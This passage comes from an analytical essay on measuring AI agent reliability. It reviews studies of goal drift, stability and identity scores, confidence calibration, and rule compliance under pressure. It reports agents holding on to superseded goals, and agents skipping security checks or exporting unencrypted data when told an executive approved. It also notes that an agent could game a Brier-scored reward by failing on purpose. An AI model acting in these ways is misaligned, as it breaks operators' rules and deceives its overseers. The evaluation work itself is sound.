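The goal-switching version was harder. GPT-4o mini pursued low emissions for 32 quarters, then ran for ten more in which it should have pursued profit, before another model took over. GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently reached zero drift within ten quarters, though the thinking version of Gemini also did when the first phase lasted 16 quarters. Most of the other models identified the right goal and spent new money accordingly, but did not sell the old clean-energy stocks, the same failure that Arike and colleagues found in 2025.

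Some of this apparent drift may be confusion about the instructions. In one run, Qwen3-235B named two of its holdings as prime candidates for sale, then kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders". Menon and colleagues had already added a sentence to the original system prompt saying that the agent's budget included money tied up in existing investments. In takeovers under investor pressure, this sentence took GPT-5-mini from partial failure to consistent success, but it made little difference to most other models.

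How often a model followed the system prompt when a user message directly contradicted it didn't reliably predict its resistance to drift. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run of this test. Qwen3-235B did so next most often, but it was among the worst at recovering from inherited drift. Both versions of Gemini mostly followed the user's message.

A further experiment shows that stable behaviour can itself be a failure. Each model pursued profit for 15 quarters. The researchers then rewrote the system prompt to demand low emissions, without mentioning the change in the conversation. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and the thinking version of Claude usually did. A score based on consistency with earlier behaviour would have ranked the models that kept pursuing profit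 above those that switched.

Departing from an assigned goal isn't always bad. Menon and colleagues repeated their tests in a simulated emergency room, where the agent was told to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, whatever their condition. The drift score was the number of pairs of patients in the wrong order, divided by the largest number possible. Most models recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. Because the score measures only how closely the agent follows the instruction, an agent that moved a dying uninsured patient to the front raised its drift score by doing what most doctors would want. Menon and colleagues also warn that an agent with a bad goal would be more dangerous, and harder to correct, if it never drifted.

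### The Agent Stability Index

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes a measure of departure from earlier behaviour for systems in which one agent passes work to several specialists over hundreds of interactions. The measure, called the Agent Stability Index, uses the first 20 interactions as a baseline and compares later behaviour with it on twelve components in four groups.

| Group and weight | Component | What it is based on |
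|---|---|---|
| Response consistency, 0.30 | Output similarity | Closeness in meaning of answers to equivalent inputs |
| | Decision pathway | Edit distance between chains of reasoning |
| | Confidence | Divergence between predicted and actual accuracy |
| Tool usage, 0.25 | Selection | Chi-squared statistic for how often each tool is called |
| | Sequence | Edit distance between lists of tool calls |
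| | Parameters | Kullback–Leibler divergence between the values passed to tools |
| Coordination, 0.25 | Agreement | Share of joint decisions with a large majority or unanimity |
| | Handoffs | Average number of messages needed to delegate a task |
| | Roles | How strongly each agent is tied to particular types of task |
| Behavioural boundaries, 0.20 | Output length | Standard deviation of length divided by its mean |
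| | Errors | New clusters of error types |
| | Human intervention | Share of interactions that a person overrides or corrects |

The index is a weighted sum of the four group averages:

$$\text{ASI}=0.30\,\bar C+0.25\,\bar T+0.25\,\bar I+0.20\,\bar B$$

A value of 1 means perfect stability. Rath calculates the value over rolling windows of 50 interactions and raises an alarm when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. If each window starts one interaction after the previous one, three consecutive windows share 48 interactions, so waiting for the third gives little protection against a false alarm.

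Nobody could reproduce the index from this description, because Rath specifies that each component runs from 0 to 1 but gives no formula for scaling it. A chi-squared statistic has no upper limit, and it doubles if the agent makes twice as many calls in the same proportions. Kullback–Leibler divergence has no upper limit either, and it becomes infinite if an agent uses a value that never occurred in the reference period. Two reasonable ways to convert a divergence $D$ into a stability score are $e^{-D}$ and $1/(1+D)$, which give 0.37 and 0.50 when $D = 1$. An alarm at 0.75 therefore has no fixed meaning until someone chooses the conversions.

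Weights in a composite score are usually hard to justify, and these also let serious failures pass. If the human intervention component fell to 0 and everything else stayed perfect, the index would still be 0.93. If all three coordination components fell to 0, it would be exactly 0.75, which is not below the threshold.

Rath reports large effects from drift, but they come from a simulation. It covered 847 workflows (412 in business automation, 289 in financial analysis and 146 in compliance monitoring), with agents modelled on the characteristics of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The index fell by 0.08 per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 per 50 after the 300th. Systems with an index above 0.85 completed 87.3% of tasks, while those below 0.70 completed 50.6%.

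That fall follows from Rath's assumptions about how simulated agents change and how much the changes matter, so it is not evidence about how often real agents drift or how much drift harms them. The reported p-values below 0.001 don't strengthen the evidence about real agents, since simulating more workflows can make a p-value smaller. Although the data are simulated, the paper's discussion describes them as coming from financial-services applications, with observation windows of up to 18 months, which makes the results sound like field evidence.

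The results are also partly circular. Rath reports that drifting systems needed 0.98 human interventions per task, compared with 0.31 for stable ones, and treats this as a consequence of drift. But human intervention is one of the index's twelve components, so systems that need more of it score lower and are more likely to be classed as drifting. Two other reported consequences, conflicts between agents and token use, similarly overlap with the components for agreement rate and output length. The overlap can't account for the whole difference, because human intervention can lower the index by at most 0.07 and the two groups are at least 0.15 apart. A fair test would leave these components out of the index before using it to predict the outcomes.

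Rath's most effective single remedy has a similar problem. It adds examples from the baseline period to the prompt, using more as drift increases, and it reduced simulated drift by 70.4%. Making an agent imitate its early behaviour will raise a score for resembling that behaviour. If the first 20 interactions were poor, the remedy would preserve their faults. In the trading simulation, where the agent has to reverse its strategy when the fund reaches $5 billion, examples from the profit phase could encourage the pattern-matching that Arike and colleagues suspected of causing drift.

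The index could still help decide when a person should look at the logs. A sudden change in tool use might come from a new policy, a seasonal rush of returns or a fault, and someone who knows the shop could probably tell which. The separate components would be more useful for this than the total, which doesn't show what changed.

### Whether it is still the same agent

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, ask whether an agent remains recognisably the same over time. They define its identity as the set of attributes, such as its role and goals, that stay within a chosen distance of their earlier values. They propose five scores:

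- Identifiability is the share of fresh copies of the agent whose descriptions of themselves match a reference description.
- Continuity is the share of questions about earlier parts of a session that the agent answers correctly, such as what ID number it received at the start.
- Consistency is the share of pairs of answers that agree when the same question comes in different words.
- Persistence is how similar the agent's descriptions of itself and its goals are from one session to the next.
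- Recovery is how far corrective prompts bring the agent back after a misleading one.

Persistence comes closest to measuring drift, but its formula can miss it. Let $\bar d_{\text{next}}$ be the average distance between the agent's descriptions of itself in neighbouring sessions, and $d_{\text{largest}}$ the largest distance between its descriptions in any two sessions. Leaving out a tiny term that prevents division by zero, the score is

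$$P=1-\frac{\bar d_{\text{next}}}{d_{\text{largest}}}$$

If an agent's description moves steadily in one direction over ten sessions, each step is a ninth of the total distance, so the agent scores about 0.89 however far it has moved. An agent that alternates between two almost identical descriptions scores close to 0, because each step, though small, equals the largest distance between any of its descriptions. Comparing every session with the first, without rescaling the result, would avoid both problems.

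The experiments are only a first demonstration. Perrier and Bennett ran five, each designed to test one of the five scores, and reported every score for each experiment. GPT-4o mini served as the agent, wrote the agent's profile and evaluated its answers. All 25 results are either 0 or 1. Identifiability is 0 in every experiment. Perrier and Bennett interpret this to mean that the agent persistently fails to state its name and role reliably, but they add that a less strict matching rule might give a different result. Consistency is 0 in the experiment designed to test it, which used paraphrases of factual questions such as the capital of France. GPT-4o mini can surely answer that question, so the rule for deciding whether two answers match was probably too strict there as well.

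In one experiment, the distances between descriptions showed that the agent's role, version number and confidence threshold had moved well away from their starting values by the sixth turn, while its main directive and catchphrase had hardly changed. An overall identity score would therefore depend heavily on which attributes the evaluator included, and a catchphrase matters much less than a directive.

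Perrier and Bennett also gave the agents planning tasks to test whether a stable identity was associated with better performance. They call the relationship "not straightforward". Agents often planned well despite an identifiability score of 0. In the persistence experiment, agents scored 1 both with and without a memory of the previous session, but those without it produced better plans.

Agents' self-descriptions are weak evidence of what they will do. Several of the models that Menon and colleagues tested stated the right goal and still kept the wrong stocks, so a score based on their descriptions would have missed the failure. Perrier and Bennett outline a better experiment, which would disrupt an agent's identity partway through a task of 10 to 15 steps, restore it in some runs but not others, and compare the rest of the agent's work with its work in undisturbed runs. They acknowledge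 that their current scores cover short periods, and that over weeks or months an agent may change because it has adapted.

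## Foresight about success and consequences

An agent's statements about itself may not match its behavior, but anyone can check its predictions against what happens next. "Foresight" covers three kinds of prediction: whether the agent will succeed, what effects its actions will have, and what will happen in the wider world. In Mei's case, the first would be an estimate of how likely the agent is to handle her request correctly, the second a prediction that filing the return will rule out the exchange, and the third a forecast of how many pet beds customers will send back next month. The Princeton reliability scores and most of the experiments with agents cover only the first kind.

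### Scoring stated confidence

Calibration is the agreement between an agent's stated confidence and its actual rate of success. Rabanser and colleagues sort runs into ten bins by stated confidence, so that runs at 80% to 90% go together, and calculate

$$P_{\text{cal}}=1-\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar y_b-\bar c_b\big|$$

Here bin $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ runs, $\bar c_b$ is the average confidence in those runs, and $\bar y_b$ is the share of them that succeeded. The sum is called the expected calibration error. If an agent states 80% confidence for every run in a bin and 60% of them succeed, that bin has an error of 0.2.

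Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates successes from failures. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Only the order of the confidence values matters, so an agent that halved them all would keep the same AUROC. The formula in the Princeton paper leaves out ties, so an agent that always states the same confidence would score 0. Princeton University's methodology page includes ties.

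The Brier score combines both properties. In the Princeton version, where higher is better, it is

$$P_{\text{Brier}}=1-\frac1N\sum_i (c_i-y_i)^2$$

where $c_i$ is the stated confidence and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that an agent gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, gives the reason in one line. If the true chance is $p$, the expected score is

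$$1-p(1-p)-(c-p)^2$$

The agent's statement affects only the last term, which is zero when $c=p$. With a 70% chance of success, an agent that states 70% expects a score of 0.79, and one that states 100% expects 0.70. A rule based on the absolute difference, $1-|c-y|$, isn't proper, because the honest agent would expect 0.58 and the one that states 100% would expect 0.70.

An agent can also get a higher Brier-based score by being more capable, without being more honest. Suppose one agent succeeds on 90% of its runs and always states 0.9, while another succeeds on half and always states 0.5. Both have perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.5, so neither can tell its successful runs from its failed ones. The first agent scores 0.91 and the second 0.75 only because the first is more capable.

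A third agent also succeeds half the time, but it states a 0.8 chance of success for half of its runs and 0.2 for the rest, and both figures are accurate. It is the only one of the three whose warnings are useful, with an AUROC of 0.80, yet its score of 0.84 is below the first agent's 0.91. A fairer test compares each agent's score with $1-a(1-a)$, the score it would get by always stating its average success rate $a$. The first two agents match this baseline, and the third beats it by 0.09.

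### What the Princeton study found

Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent for a confidence figure only after each run had ended, when it could still see the full conversation. The prompt told it to consider whether it had met errors and completed every step. The scores therefore measure self-assessment, not prediction. A shop could use such figures to decide which of yesterday's returns to check, but they come too late to stop the agent from filing Mei's return wrongly.

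Calibration has improved noticeably. Earlier models often reported high confidence in runs that had failed, while newer ones, Claude models in particular, give confidence estimates closer to their actual success rates. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model consistently underconfident on GAIA. Some of the measured error may come from wrong answer keys rather than the agents' mistakes.

Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but stagnated or worsened on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's narrow set of actions and the customer's reactions make success easier to judge there. That might explain the improvement, but agents still judge their success less well on τ-bench than on GAIA. Across the 15 agents, the AUROC averages 0.72 on GAIA and, judging from the combined leaderboard, only about 0.56 on τ-bench.

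The table compares three agents on both benchmarks. The GAIA figures come from the leaderboard on Princeton's *Benchmark* page, and the others come from Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and its counterparts for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku. The last column shows the score each agent would get by always stating its average success rate.

| Agent and benchmark | Success rate | Calibration | AUROC | Brier-based score | Constant answer |
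|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, GAIA | 12.9% | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.2, GAIA | 33.2% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

On GAIA, only two of the 15 agents clearly beat the constant answer. GPT-5.2 equals it and the other 12 fall short. For those 12, a user who knew the agent's success rate would make better probability estimates by ignoring its stated confidence. The confidence figures could still be useful for ranking runs, since even Claude 3 Haiku's figures, which are far too high, rank its GAIA runs fairly well.

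The leaderboard also contains a real case of ability raising the Brier-based score. One agent completes 79.2% of GAIA tasks and has a Brier-based score of 0.80, but its AUROC is only 0.57. GPT-5.2 has a much better AUROC of 0.80, but its Brier-based score is 0.78 because it completes only a third of the tasks. The Princeton group bases its overall predictability rating on the Brier-based score alone, so the rating would put the first agent ahead of GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2 would be the better choice for a user who wants to be warned about failures.

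The τ-bench figures are also imprecise. GPT-5.5's percentages correspond to 78 runs, which would be three per task instead of the five the paper describes. Only 16 of those runs failed, so even if the runs were independent, an AUROC of 0.72 would have an uncertainty range of about 0.6 to 0.85.

### Asking before and during the task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python problems before attempting them. The researchers switched off extended reasoning so that models couldn't solve a problem before giving an estimate. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the problems they could solve from those they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, except in the Claude family.

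In their second experiment, overconfidence could lose a model money. The model received nine work contracts in a row, each for one Python problem, and could see the results of its earlier contracts. It could decline a contract, or accept it and gain $1 for success or lose $1 for failure. The researchers chose problems that the model had an even chance of solving, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

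GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of those offered, and its profits rose although its AUROC did not. Declining at random wouldn't have helped, because the contracts it kept would still have been even bets. Sonnet must have had some ability to identify bad contracts from the start, which it used once it became more cautious. Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' choices were roughly rational given their stated probabilities, which suggests that those probabilities reflect whatever guides the models' decisions.

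To test longer tasks, the researchers gave ten models 499 SWE-bench Verified tasks and asked them to estimate their chance of success after every tool call. The researchers expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task, but only four of the ten had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting their answer than after the first step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first made their estimates better at separating successes from failures, but it then slowly rose on the failing tasks too. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

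*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder software tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. One instance of a model attempted the tasks, and another instance of the same model estimated the chance of success, either from the task and the code alone or after seeing the finished patch. In a variant, the second instance was told to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

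| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before seeing the patch than after. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the judge from how hard the task is. In one case, a judge initially estimated a 45% chance of success because the worker would need to know an exact setting name in the Chromium browser. After seeing a tidy patch, the judge raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. None of the before-and-after differences is statistically significant, and the agreement between the three models is weaker support than three independent results would be,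 because all three faced the same 100 tasks.

The bug hunt reduced overconfidence, but GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount on good and bad patches. A simple statistical correction of the original estimates cut the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug hunt. This isn't evidence of foresight either, since always answering 35% would have given no calibration error. The other two models lowered their estimates more on bad patches, which would be a gain in discrimination, but these results weren't significant.

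Judges that watched a run in progress usually became less confident that it would succeed, whereas Barkan and colleagues found that Sonnet models became more confident. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, which was below its actual success rate. Its confidence fell by an average of 46 points in runs that succeeded and 38 in runs that failed, so a rule that stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped some that were going to succeed. The two studies used different models and tasks, and in one of them the working agent judged itself, so it is unclear which difference reversed the trend.

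*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found overconfidence with all three of its methods for eliciting confidence. It suggests that an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it instead of criticising it. This can't be the full explanation, because Kaddour and colleagues' judges were overconfident about patches they hadn't written. GPT-5.2-Codex favoured its own patches by 23 percentage points, but Gemini gave higher estimates to GPT's patches than to its own. Both models were overconfident whether or not they had written the patches.

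### Knowing the task and knowing the run

An agent can discriminate well because it recognises hard tasks, or because it notices when an attempt is going badly. How much it can know in advance depends on its consistency. The steady agent from earlier always fails the same four tasks, so it could in principle predict every result before starting. The erratic agent has a 60% chance on every task. Its best forecast before starting is 0.6 each time, which gives an AUROC of 0.5, and it can do better only by noticing signs of success or failure during the run. Poor discrimination in advance may therefore come from unstable behaviour rather than poor self-knowledge.

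Hathidara separates these abilities by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, matched by step number. Without the step matching, an agent could get a good AUROC just by lowering its confidence as a run goes on, because runs that last many steps often fail.

Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to state its chance of eventual success at every step, using the Brier score as part of the reward. On recorded runs in three simulated environments, training raised AUROC from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. But a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored 0.79–0.86, and beat the trained agent in two of the three environments. After Hathidara removed the effect of both factors, the trained agent's AUROC was 0.63–0.81, while the untrained agent's was close to 0.5. So the training taught the model something beyond those two factors,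 but less than the first figures suggest.

He then trained the agent on its own live attempts at household tasks in a text game. Four versions of the reward raised AUROC over the first three steps by 0.05 to 0.10. A version that rewarded only the correct format for stating confidence raised it by 0.02, which could be chance. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could recognise tasks it was likely to fail from its first step, but it had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such an agent would be more useful for deciding which tasks to hand to a person than for deciding when to abandon a run.

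An agent trained on the Brier score alone could get a perfect score by failing every task on purpose and stating a confidence of zero. Hathidara's live training also rewarded success, and the agent's success rate did not fall.

### Predicting the effects of actions

Mei's agent could correctly predict that it will file her return without an error, but not foresee that the return uses up the only change allowed on her order. A confidence score wouldn't measure this kind of foresight. To test it, an evaluator could pause the agent before each action that changes the database and have it list what will be different afterwards. A program would then carry out the action in a copy of the shop's database and compare the results with the list.

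Scoring these predictions is difficult. If filing the return creates a refund, changes the order's status and rules out an exchange, an agent that lists only the first two effects gets two out of three, even though it missed the one that matters most to Mei. An agent could catch every effect by listing everything conceivable, so the score also has to count false alarms. Some effects, such as losing the option to exchange, don't appear in the database until someone tries to use that option.

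The nearest evidence in these studies comes from Kaddour and colleagues' judges. They could read the patched code but not run it, so they had to work out what it would do to estimate whether it would pass its tests. One patch that failed was supposed to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier. The standard judge assessed it as a sensible one-line addition and put its chance of passing at 85%. The bug-hunting judge traced the data further, found that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and put the chance at 25%.

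The standard judges had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58, which suggests that they rarely traced consequences this well. However, they only had to predict whether the patch would succeed, and a judge can get that right for the wrong reason. The test also can't show whether an agent would foresee the side effects of a patch that passes.

### Forecasting events

Live forecasting tests such as ForecastBench ask about events whose outcome nobody knows yet, so the answers can't be in the model's training data. They take questions from prediction markets and from regularly updated data such as economic statistics. A model states a probability, and the benchmark calculates the squared error once the outcome is known. A forecast of 70% for something that happens scores 0.09, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Lower scores are better, unlike on the Princeton scale.

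Comparisons between forecasters have to account for question difficulty, because a model that answered mostly easy questions would look better than one that answered mostly hard ones. A model that can see a prediction market's current price can do well by copying it. Copying may be a sensible way to forecast, but it shows little about the model's own judgement.

A good forecasting score also doesn't show that an agent knows its own limits. Predicting next month's inflation takes knowledge of past rates and current news, while predicting success at Mei's task takes knowledge of how the agent handles multi-part requests. An agent can also affect its own success, which it can't do with the inflation rate. If it expects to fail and stops trying, its prediction will come true.

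None of these studies gave the same agents all three kinds of test, so they provide no direct evidence that skill at one carries over to another. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because even skill at self-assessment doesn't reliably carry over between benchmarks. GPT-5.2's AUROC was 0.80 on GAIA and 0.57 on τ-bench, while GPT-5.5's was similar on both. A shop that wants to know whether an agent can predict its own mistakes when handling customer returns would therefore have to test it on that task.

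## Compliance with rules while pursuing a task

Mei's agent could file her return correctly, and correctly predict that it would, without ever asking her to confirm. τ-bench's grader would give that run a full score, whereas compliance scores are meant to detect that the agent didn't ask for confirmation.

### Building a compliance rate

A compliance rate needs a list of rules, a way to detect violations and a denominator.

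The list of violations also has to include exceptions. Rabanser and colleagues tell their judge that an airline agent may show a customer her own booking but not someone else's, and that refusing a cancellation the policy forbids is correct. Without such exceptions, the judge could penalize an agent for correct behavior.

Either a program or an LLM judge can check whether an agent broke a rule, but a program may be stricter than the rule itself. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) checks whether an agent asked for consent by measuring how closely its message matches a required wording. An agent that asked clearly in its own words could fail that check.

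A compliance rate can depend heavily on the choice of denominator. Suppose Mei's shop has ten rules and its agent handles 100 conversations. In 20 of them it files a return without asking first, and it breaks no other rule. Its compliance is 80% if the shop counts conversations, but 98% if it counts each rule in each conversation, because the agent broke 20 out of 1,000. If only 25 conversations involved filing a return, the agent asked first in 5 of them, so its compliance with that rule when it applied was 20%. This last figure is the most useful for judging the rule, but it is also the hardest to calculate, since someone has to work out when each rule applied.

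A compliance rate means little unless the success rate is reported with it. An agent that does nothing never files a return without asking, so it would score 100% on the first two counts and have no score on the third.

### Crediting only compliant successes

Levy and colleagues, at IBM, combine the two in one measure. They attached 3,057 rules to 375 tasks in three web applications: a platform for software teams, the back office of an online shop and a customer database. The rules cover matters such as asking before deleting a record, staying out of certain pages and not inventing missing data. Where rules conflict, the organisation's come first, then the user's preferences, then the instructions for the task. Completion under policy is

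$$\text{CuP}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}C_t\,\mathbf 1[V_t=0]$$

where $C_t$ is 1 if the agent completes task $t$, and $V_t$ is the number of violations. A partial version gives credit if the agent passes at least one of a task's checks without breaking a rule. An idle agent scores zero on both. A separate risk ratio divides the violations of each type by the number of rules of that type.

Three agents built on GPT-4o completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved a violation. These figures are generous because a task counted if any one of three attempts succeeded. When every attempt had to succeed without a violation, the scores were 2% to 5%.

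WebVoyager completed 12.8% of tasks, and 10.3% within the rules, so it lost about a fifth of its successes to rule violations, while the other two agents lost about two-fifths. Levy and colleagues attribute this smaller loss to WebVoyager seldom reaching the points where rules applied. Its risk ratios were high for the rules on asking for consent and not improvising, at 0.176 and 0.221.

Completion under policy was 18.2% on tasks with one rule and 7.1% on tasks with five or more, although the agents completed about as many tasks in both groups. Levy and colleagues conclude that agents lack robust ways of handling several constraints at once. However, more rules also mean more chances to break one. If the agents completed 24.3% of tasks in both groups, they obeyed the single rule in about 75% of the tasks they completed. If they obeyed each of five rules independently at that rate, completion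 under policy would be $0.243\times0.75^5$, or 5.8%, slightly below the actual 7.1%. The risk ratio per task did rise with the number of rule types in force, which may mean that agents do have trouble handling several rules at once.

### MAC-Bench and pressure to break the rules

Under the completion-under-policy measure, a clumsy request for consent disqualifies a run just as a deleted customer record does. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead weights rules by severity, and tests whether agents still obey the rules when someone pushes the agents to break them.

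Language models build most of the MAC-Bench benchmark. One model extracts 847 rules from legal and technical texts, including European and Chinese data-protection law, the EU's AI Act and standard lists of software weaknesses. A second writes 4,128 tasks that are harder to complete if the agent follows the rules, such as producing a salary report in a hurry. A third builds a mock company for each task, with working databases, servers and files, and varies the data to produce more than 20,640 test cases for each model tested. A fixed program or an LLM judge then checks the agent's full trajectory against the rules.

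The scenarios apply four kinds of pressure:

- Authority: the request comes from a chief executive or another senior person.
- Urgency: there is a tight deadline, often with serious consequences.
- Empathy: the requester makes a personal appeal or invokes a favour.
- Obfuscation: the instructions are vague enough to allow a permissive reading.

For each run $i$, the violation score is the weighted share of the applicable rules that the agent broke. With $v_{i,r}=1$ for a broken rule and $w_r$ for its severity,

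$$\text{Violation}_i=\frac{\sum_r w_r v_{i,r}}{\sum_r w_r},\qquad \text{CR}=1-\frac1N\sum_i\text{Violation}_i$$

CR is what Zhao and colleagues call the compliance rate. It isn't the share of runs without a violation, since a run that breaks one of four equally serious rules counts as 75% compliant. They combine it with the success rate, SR, in a compliance-weighted success rate:

$$\text{CSR}=\text{SR}\times\big(1-\alpha(1-\text{CR})\big)$$

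The constant $\alpha$ sets the cost of breaking rules. They set it to 1, which makes the score simply $\text{SR}\times\text{CR}$.

Multiplying average success by average compliance hides whether the successful runs were also the compliant ones. For example, two agents might each succeed in half their runs, and each obey every rule in half their runs and break every rule in the rest. Both would have a compliance-weighted success rate of 25%. But if the first agent succeeds only in its compliant runs and the second only in its non-compliant runs, completion under policy would be 50% for the first and 0% for the second.

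The "Machiavellian gap" is meant to detect agents that keep succeeding under pressure by giving up on the rules. It compares the fall in compliance with the fall in success:

$$\text{MG}=\big|(\text{CR}_{\text{base}}-\text{CR}_{\text{pressure}})-(\text{SR}_{\text{base}}-\text{SR}_{\text{pressure}})\big|$$

Because the formula takes an absolute value, it doesn't distinguish a fall in compliance from an equal fall in success. If both start at 98% and one falls to 50% while the other holds, the gap is 48 points whichever one fell.

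For their main results, Zhao and colleagues instead report success minus compliance, because they found that performance without pressure was above 98%. In their data on the separate pressures, compliance without pressure was 94% to 96% for three of the models, so the shortcut is off by a few points for those. The table gives the results under authority and urgency combined.

| Model | Success | Compliance | Compliance-weighted success | Gap |
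|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | 91.4% | 52.1% | 47.6% | 39.3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 94.5% | 45.6% | 43.1% | 48.9 |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 38.5% | 37.3% | 58.3 |
| GPT-5 | 98.2% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 63.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 93.7% | 32.1% | 30.1% | 61.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 97.1% | 28.4% | 27.6% | 68.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.2% | 28.5% | 26.6% | 64.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.6% | 25.1% | 22.7% | 65.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87.1% | 22.4% | 19.5% | 64.7 |
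| DeepSeek V3 | 93.9% | 19.8% | 18.6% | 74.1 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 81.5% | 21.7% | 17.7% | 59.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.3% | 18.2% | 15.5% | 67.1 |

Success varies much less than compliance across the models, so the combined score ranks them almost exactly as compliance alone would. The gap can be misleading, since a developer could narrow it by making an agent less competent. GPT-5 both succeeds and complies more often than Mixtral, but its gap is larger because Mixtral fails more tasks.

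Zhao and colleagues also tested six models under each pressure separately. The table shows their compliance.

| Model | No pressure | Authority | Obfuscation | Urgency | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 99.2% | 78.5% | 84.3% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 62.1% | 86.5% | 75.4% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 96.0% | 42.8% | 52.4% | 59.3% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 40.2% | 48.3% | 62.5% | 71.4% |
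| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 35.6% | 41.7% | 48.9% | 55.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 95.3% | 30.1% | 38.9% | 45.8% | 52.1% |

Claims of authority had the largest effect on every model, lowering compliance by 49 points on average. Agents skipped security checks or exported unencrypted data when told that an executive had given permission. Zhao and colleagues suggest that vague instructions are most dangerous for smaller models because they can't reason their way to a cautious reading. But obfuscation lowered GPT-5's compliance by 51 points and GPT-4o's by 12, which doesn't fit that explanation.

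The models scored high without pressure, so they could follow most of the rules, and ignorance can't explain the violations. But the scores don't establish that the models were "cunning", as Zhao and colleagues put it, because an agent that skips a check on a chief executive's orders may just be deferring to the wrong person.

Compliance also varied by subject. For the five models with published breakdowns, it was 10% to 40% in privacy, finance and software operations, and 25% to 60% in code security and ethics. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low scores in privacy and software operations to rules that require several steps in order, because agents can skip those steps and still finish the task. These figures are probably rough, since 22 of the 25 are multiples of five.

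### One agent or several

All the results by model come from AutoGen, a framework in which a coordinating agent assigns subtasks to other agents. To see how much the choice of framework mattered, Zhao and colleagues ran GPT-4o in four frameworks under the same combined pressure.

| Framework | Arrangement | Success | Compliance | Success × compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | One agent that alternates reasoning and action | 88.5% | 72.1% | 63.8% |
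| ChatDev | Several agents that debate decisions | 89.1% | 70.3% | 62.6% |
| MetaGPT | Several agents with fixed roles and procedures | 91.8% | 65.7% | 60.3% |
| AutoGen | A coordinator and subordinate agents | 96.8% | 38.5% | 37.3% |

GPT-4o's compliance differed by 34 points between frameworks, the same as the gap between the best and worst of the 12 models in AutoGen. The models might therefore rank quite differently in another framework, and each compliance figure describes a model and its framework together.

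Zhao and colleagues attribute AutoGen's low compliance to diffusion of responsibility, where an agent told only to write a database query doesn't consider whether anyone should run it. This is plausible, but ChatDev also has several agents and complies nearly as well as the single agent. If dividing the work is the problem, having agents review each other's decisions may largely solve it. The frameworks also differ in their built-in instructions, so a fairer test would change only how the work is divided.

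### How serious the violations are

The Princeton study reports how often agents break rules separately from how bad the violations are. If $v_i$ is the set of rules broken in run $i$, compliance is the share of the $N$ runs in which that set is empty:

$$S_{\text{comp}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[v_i=\emptyset]$$

For runs with a violation, Rabanser and colleagues take the weight $w_i$ of the worst one, which is 0.25 if its severity is low, 0.5 if medium and 1.0 if high. The harm-severity score and the overall safety score are

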